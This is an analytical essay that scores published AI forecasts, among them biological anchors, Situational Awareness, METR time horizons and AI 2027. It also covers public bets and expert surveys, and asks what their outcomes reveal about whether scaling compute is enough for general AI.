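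Nobody knew the right comparison, so Cotra used several, which she called anchors. Some assumed that the network would have to learn to plan over seconds, others over much longer periods. One anchor counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution over the compute required, then estimated how fast developers' effective compute would grow:

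yearly growth = growth in spending × fall in the price of compute × improvement in algorithms

Each possible requirement then had a date at which developers could first afford it. The dates centred on the 2050s.

Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says Cotra's report was right about a lot. She came close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by 30% a year, while later estimates from Epoch AI put the figure at 200%. As a result, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

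The table shows how much this matters if growth stays constant and transformative AI needs ten billion times the effective compute of 2020, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 times | 18 |
| Cotra's, with only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 11 |
| Epoch AI's | 10.7 times | 10 |

Cotra based her estimated rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Even the unadjusted rate would have been much too low. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

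Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model in 2023, got a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the date became 2030. Alexander takes this as good news for forecasting because he thinks correcting a couple of numbers would have produced an excellent forecast. But 2030 hasn't arrived, and Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he co-wrote another forecast of early general AI. The correction shows that the model can produce a date many people now find plausible, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

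The compute requirement is still untested. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of her comparisons had little to do with machine learning, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If he is right, the requirement could be far too high or far too low.

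Cotra's forecast is a budgeted claim about sufficiency. Her mistake about algorithms counts against an auxiliary assumption, and it made general AI seem further away than it now does. But correcting it also weakens the claim that progress comes mainly from scale. On a logarithmic scale, more compute supplied about 80% of the growth she expected in effective compute, and only about 54% under Epoch AI's figures. (The division isn't clean, because some algorithms save more compute at larger scales.)

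A failure would count against the sufficiency version only if developers had reached an amount of effective compute that was almost certainly enough under her distribution. At the median requirement, failure would have a 50% chance under the same distribution.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, of effective compute. He expected more computing power and better algorithms to each add about half an order of magnitude a year. He also expected progress from "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think, but he didn't put a number on it.

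In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that more compute, better algorithms and the development of chatbots into agents would produce another jump by 2027 like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He found it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that records public forecasts about AI, tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's. Four are enough to show how differently they can be scored:

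| Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year | About right |
| Training compute grows about 3.2 times a year | Right until mid-2025, then behind unless companies have hidden larger runs |
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of exams, doubtful for jobs |
| Models can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not yet due |

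*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, ranging from just under three to about four times a year. For computing power, the rule implies that Grok 4, trained about three years after GPT-4, should have used about 32 times as much compute, but it used about 25 times as much. By late 2026 the largest run should have reached 100 times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI lists no run near that size.

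The claim about graduates didn't specify how to judge whether it had come true. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest capability scores, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. If the claim was meant to be about examinations, however, one could fairly say it came true early.

The 2027 forecast is a claim about sufficiency with a date and an approximate amount of compute. If effective compute grows as Aschenbrenner expected and models still can't do the job, that should count against scaling. If developers train smaller models than he expected, only his forecast of compute has failed. The weak point is unhobbling, which has no number attached to it, so a supporter can always say that developers hadn't unhobbled the models enough. "Strikingly plausible" also isn't a probability, so nobody can give the forecast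 a Brier score.

### METR's time horizon

Many later forecasts extend a trend in what models can do and leave compute out. The most popular trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results.

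Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours, meaning it has even odds of success on a five-hour task, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then two to one on a task of two and a half hours and four to one on a task of 75 minutes. Odds of four to one are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 75 minutes. A forecast has to specify which horizon it refers to, since the two can differ by a factor of four or more.

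In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, the leading model's horizon was about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

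The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

Even if AI time horizons double steadily, progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

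METR has also changed the test. In January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models, most of them within the old margins of error. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. A forecaster who wrote only "METR's time horizon" would now have to argue about which version counts.

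The chart plots horizons against release dates, so it can show that progress continues but not that scale causes it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses the chart to estimate that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The reasoning is presumably that developers can multiply a small part of their budget quickly, but a large part can grow only about as fast as the whole. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year after reinforcement learning reaches that share, this account of compute's role will be wrong.

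### AI 2027 and the ECI trend

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might automate AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later because they spread more than half of the probability over the years after it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

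Their best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no training run had yet used more compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 suggests that Grok 4's had, but either way the largest runs had grown less than the scenario assumed. That could explain some of the slower progress, which would then count against the compute forecast. It could equally mean that most of the progress that did occur had little to do with larger runs.

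The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has revised its dates several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AIs better at research than any human would probably arrive in 2027. It disclosed that even the forecasters' most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of the AI-driven speed-up implied by METR's estimate at under 4%.

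They deserve credit for publishing that figure. Still, each forecast needs its own score, because a forecaster who moves the date with every piece of news will always end up close to the truth. These forecasts also depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research. If 2027 ends without such systems, that speedup may have been weaker than expected, and the sufficiency version could still be true.

The ECI trend has been a good forecast, though slightly too low. Cotra forecast a top score of 169 for 2026, which is about what the trend of 14 points a year gives, and Claude Fable 5.2 had passed that by November. Like METR's chart, the trend is not a forecast about compute.

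### Todd finds that most forecasters expected too little

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted pretty well.

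Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low:

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | On track in October |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year | Possibly too high |

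He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters had done better over a shorter period. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low for a hacking test. Respondents expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Much of the general underestimate Todd describes therefore comes from 2026. His examples also aren't independent, since one surprise, such as the success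 of reinforcement learning on mathematics, could cause several of the misses.

The results count against predictions that progress would stall, but they are weaker evidence about scale. Todd's main claim in March 2025 was that four things would keep working until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more compute for answering, and better software around the model. He says all four have. The first three can use more compute, which fits Amodei's broad version of the hypothesis, but a benchmark score can't show how much each one contributed.

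### Naam finds much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

A month later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued that the trends mislead people about real work. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how well AI did research tasks inside the two companies. Naam compared these with an extrapolation that converts ECI scores into METR time horizons. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

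Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the gaps to factors of 33 and 41. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. In October Todd thought an 80% horizon of about 6 hours by the end of the year was on track, far below the 26.7 hours that Naam criticises. Some of the gap must therefore come from the conversion, not just from METR's measurements.

Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, perhaps because a needed file is missing. Impossible tasks can make the measured 80% horizon much shorter than the true one. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, a model has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its odds of success on a possible task must then be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If halving a task's length doubles those odds, the measured horizon will be a quarter of the true one. If more than 20%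 of tasks are impossible, the model has no measured 80% horizon at all.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain this so easily. This result matters more for forecasting, because an extrapolation can start at the wrong level and still predict the rate of progress correctly. But the finding covers four months at one company. Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found a large acceleration, and blames the company for not releasing more.

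Naam and Todd can both be right. Todd mostly scored benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where a computer or an accountant can check the result, while Naam looked at messier work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam's figures count against that inference. They would count against scaling only if the companies had shown that larger models do no better on the same internal tasks, but nothing Naam cites compares models by compute.

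### What a miss would count against

| Forecast | Version it tests | When a miss would count against that version | When it would count only against an auxiliary assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Sufficiency | Developers pass nearly every requirement in her distribution without success | Prices, spending or algorithms change at a different rate |
| Aschenbrenner's AI researcher by 2027 | Sufficiency | Effective compute grows as predicted and models still can't do the work | Training runs or algorithms fall behind |
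| METR's time horizon | None by itself; scores on software tasks | Horizons stop growing although the same recipe gets much more compute | Compute stops growing, or the tasks no longer separate the models |
| *AI 2027* | Sufficiency, combined with automated research | AI fails to reach the predicted level despite the predicted compute and research speed-up | AI speeds up research less than expected |
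| The ECI trend | None by itself; average scores | The average stops rising although the same recipe gets much more compute | Companies spend less, or change what they train for |

Forecasters could test the role of scale more directly by making their forecasts conditional on compute. For example, a forecaster could give a developer an 80% chance of gaining 25 ECI points in two years if its largest training run grows tenfold, and a 20% chance if the run stays the same size. A set of such forecasts for several developers would fail if the developers that held compute steady improved as fast as those that scaled up.

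The answer would matter even to people who expect AI to take over AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that much algorithmic progress may depend on methods that only work at new scales. In that case, automated researchers would slow down once compute stopped growing. He counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this, but developers were still adding compute when METR did its assessment.

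## Stated refutation criteria, expert surveys and public bets

Someone whose forecast fails can usually blame chips, funding or timing, but that is harder if they said beforehand what would change their mind. Critics of scaling have stated such criteria more often than its advocates, and people on both sides have also bet money.

### What critics said would change their minds

Chollet gave the most specific answer. In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked him what would convince him that a language model was on the path to general AI. Chollet wanted "a critical mass of cases" in which a model met a task unlike anything in its training data and adapted on the fly. Patel suggested a score of 80% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach it within a year, but agreed that such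 a score would "quite possibly" mean general AI was on track. His condition was that developers not train the model on puzzles meant to anticipate the test. He accepted a little practice to teach basic ideas, but not training on tens of millions of puzzles.

OpenAI's o3 passed 80% that December, after training on the benchmark's public puzzles. In a statement quoted by Willison, Chollet called the result surprising and important, and said intuitions about AI would have to change. But ARC Prize credited that year's progress to new ideas, and described o3's predecessor o1 as a move beyond pure deep learning. An advocate of scaling can answer that o3 is a language model with more training and more time to think. Chollet had fixed a score and limited the training data, but had not said what still counted as a language model, so both sides could claim the result.

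Chollet also told Patel that models might automate most remote jobs by memorisation, as long as the work never changed, and still not be intelligent. The models' economic success would therefore not refute his view. He did make one checkable prediction, that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024.

Marcus has published lists of language model failures since January 2020, when he took GPT-2's mistakes as a sign that it was time to consider other approaches. In 2022, Alexander gave an improved GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got five to seven right (*My Bet*). This is weaker evidence for scale than it looks, because Marcus had picked the prompts that GPT-2 failed, and a model no better than GPT-2 but with different weaknesses would have got some of them right. OpenAI had also improved GPT-3 in ways other than size.

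Marcus then proposed a bet on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He predicted that if it had "basically the same architecture but with more data", he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. The offer held the method fixed, which is rare, but it did not specify how many failures they would need to find to win. Alexander turned it down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find plenty.

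In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker declined to set a test, arguing that no single benchmark can settle an empirical question because researchers need better tests as they learn more. He doubted that larger models would stop making the mistakes Marcus had found, but thought that even if they did, it would not show that general AI was near. He considered "general intelligence" a meaningless idea, since what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the surroundings. A set of tests with pass marks would answer his objection to a single benchmark. If he is right that "general intelligence" is meaningless, the sufficiency version is too unclear to test, rather than false.

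In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked Marcus for writing that deep learning was hitting a wall, joking that cars with AI driving aids weren't hitting walls either. evjang (2024) also counts him among the many researchers who doubt that deep learning alone, such as a transformer trained to predict text, can reach human-level intelligence. These positions are compatible, because deep learning could keep improving without reaching that level.

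### Advocates rarely name a refuting result

It is much harder to find an advocate of scaling who has said what would refute it. An advocate has to describe a future failure and the amount of compute at which it would count against scaling, whereas a critic can point to something that today's models get wrong.

Alexander came close in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, where he published five probabilities. Two had a deadline of 2030. He was 97% sure that someone would release a language model that even Marcus admitted was significantly better, and 66% sure of one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The other three concerned the first general AI, whenever it arrives:

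- 90% that it will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3
- 66% that, in addition, nobody will have had to build in symbolic systems of the kind Marcus recommends
- 40% that it will need no further paradigm shift at all

The last claim is close to the sufficiency version, and one of scaling's best-known defenders thought it more likely false than true. He also set a generous standard, allowing general AI to differ from the models of 2022 about as much as those differed from the AI of 2015. The transformer appeared between those dates, so a comparable invention might not count as a paradigm shift. If general AI never arrives, nobody can score the three forecasts.

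### The image bet and the premature victory

Alexander also made a bet. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Alexander expected a model that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution might require general AI.

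They bet $100 on five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw each prompt ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Branwen would judge any disagreement. (Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gave the stake as $3,000.)

These terms were easier to meet than they sound. A model that draws a prompt correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture in ten attempts. If it has that same success rate on all five prompts, it has a 77% chance of passing at least three.

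Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* because he thought Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Readers objected, and graders at Surge AI accepted only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters had put a 90% chance on a win by the end of 2023, but the best model then passed only two prompts.

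GPT-4o passed all five in June 2025, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", or combine parts correctly. Marcus's *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* accepted that Alexander had won but called this a motte-and-bailey argument, because it replaced the modest claim of passing five prompts with the bold claim of mastery. The prompts had also been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times.

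The charge is fair as far as the word "master" goes, although Alexander's own post included a harder prompt that GPT-4o failed. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The larger problem with using the bet to test scaling is that Alexander's reason for betting was about model size, but the terms let any kind of image model win the bet for him.

### Marcus against Musk and Brundage

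Musk said in May 2022 that general AI would probably exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, and supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out five tasks, of which AI would have to do at least three:

1. Watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
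3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
5. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk had not replied when the article appeared, and unless he accepts, there will be no bet to settle in 2029. Marcus would probably lose money if Musk accepted. By early 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

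Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk had not taken that bet either by the time Marcus wrote *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, and Musk would almost certainly have lost it.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. He and Marcus published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list keeps four of the Musk tasks, drops the cooking task, and adds obituaries, legal briefs, unfamiliar video games, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI can do the other seven, Brundage needs at least one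 of the last three to win.

If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of his. Someone who risks R to win W should want a chance of winning above

R / (R + W)

which for Brundage is 91%. But both men have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charity depends on the result.

The terms suggest a limit of about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and rule out a completely separate system for each task. The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. That figure is out of date because AI has since learned unfamiliar games without instructions and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though the judges might not count a proof as a Nobel-calibre discovery. The terms do not restrict the method,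 so Brundage could win with a hybrid system of the kind Marcus recommends.

### Barnett on both sides

In April 2022 a forum post gave a chance of more than 30% that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. Anyone who preferred a deadline of 2030 would have to risk $3 for every $1 they could win.

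Four milestones were high scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Two were a robot that could unload a dishwasher and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The last was a training run that used more than 10^30 FLOP or hardware costing $1 billion. That milestone measures spending instead of ability, so a huge run that produced a useless model would have helped the people betting on rapid progress.

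Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline. Barnett decided that he had misjudged the benchmarks, but losing the bet did not refute his earlier claim that a huge gap separates good scores from an AI that transforms the economy. Epoch AI similarly says that forecasters can expect the same benchmark gains and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive.

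Readers also objected that someone who puts the chance of dangerous AI at 30% can refuse an even bet without contradicting themselves, and that anyone who expects a catastrophe has little use for winnings paid afterwards. One remedy for the second problem is for the sceptic to pay at once and collect a larger sum later if the world survives.

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on AI, against the economist Bryan Caplan, who held that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan would grade the exams, and another economist could hear appeals.

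GPT-4 took the same midterm three months later and got an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan refused to concede the bet but gave himself only a 10% to 15% chance of winning, "via luck". A model that earns an A on 90% of exams would miss the target of five out of six 11% of the time, which is close to his estimate. Caplan had suspected that the answers were in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 then earned another A on a new midterm, which he graded in autumn 2023 and described in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

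### What the bets test

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others made a bet that depends on economic growth rather than benchmarks. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they win if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump would not be enough.

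| Bet | The AI side wins if | Stakes, AI side first | AI side breaks even at | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander against Vitor | A model passes 3 of 5 image prompts by 1 June 2025 | $100 each | 50% | Alexander won |
| Marcus's offer to Musk | AI does 3 of 5 tasks by 2029 | Pool of $500,000 | No odds stated | No reply when published |
| Brundage against Marcus | AI does 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | Open |
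| Barnett against Caplan | AI gets an A on 5 of 6 midterms by 30 January 2029 | $500 each | 50% | Deadline ahead; Caplan expected to lose |
| Two takers against Barnett and Besiroglu | At least 2 of 7 milestones occur by 2026, or by 2030 | Even, or three to one | 50%, or 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| MacAskill and others against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | US output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | Open |

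Most of these bets depend on what AI can do by a given date, and the last depends on growth. As with the dated forecasts, the AI side could win for reasons other than scale, and the sceptics could win simply because developers bought less compute than expected. The bets are good evidence about who foresaw the pace of progress, and the sceptics who bet on benchmarks and exams mostly did badly.

### A bet that would isolate scale

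To isolate scale, the two sides would have to fix everything except the size of the training run. For example:

| Term | Draft | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One published recipe for pretraining, post-training and tools, frozen at signing | Crediting a better method to scale |
| Compute | Models of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, then one of 10^24, each with a tenth of its compute in post-training | Asking for a larger model after a failure |
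| Tasks | 40 secret tasks, written by outside judges, on which the 10^23 model scores below 10% | Training on the test |
| Scoring | New problems, one fixed prompt, one attempt each | Searching for a prompt that works |
| Result | The advocate wins if the largest model scores above 50% on at least 15 tasks, and otherwise the critic wins | Arguing afterwards about what counts |
| Cancellation | The bet is off if nobody trains the largest model by the end of 2028 | Treating a shortage of chips as a failure of scaling |

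The largest run would need only ten times the compute of Marin's 25-billion-parameter model, so an open project might manage it. The training data would have to grow with the model and come from the same mixture of text, and the critic might reasonably ask for a limit on how often text is repeated.

An advocate who lost the bet might blame a faulty training run. To guard against this, both sides could also forecast the largest model's loss. If the loss matched the forecast but the abilities did not appear, the advocate could not easily blame the training. If the loss was higher than forecast, engineers could look for a fault before the judges revealed the task scores.

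The bet would test whether a tenfold increase in scale, with one training recipe, brings abilities that smaller models lack. A bet on the sufficiency version would need a training run closer to 10^29 FLOP. No bettor could pay for that, so both sides would have to wait for a company to do the run and disclose how it did so.

### What surveys of experts add

Most AI researchers who have answered a survey about the sufficiency version doubt it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published answers from 475 people, most of them academics. 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general AI.

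The survey question did not specify a date, an amount of compute, or whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning. Someone who thought pretraining would fail but reinforcement learning would succeed could have answered either way. The respondents may also not represent the field, and staff at the companies that train the largest models had seen results that most academics had not.

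The AI100 report of November 2026 gives the joint judgement of 12 experts, not survey results. It comes from a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. The points about data and cost concern what developers can obtain and pay for, not what a larger model could do, and Nadella would count more time to reason as another kind of scaling.

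Expert opinion is weak evidence here because most experts reason from the same published results, so the 475 survey answers are far from independent. Todd found that experts' recent forecasts were also too low. A survey would be more useful if respondents estimated the probability that a specified training recipe, given 10^27 FLOP, would pass a specified set of tasks, and if their answers were published before anyone trained the model.
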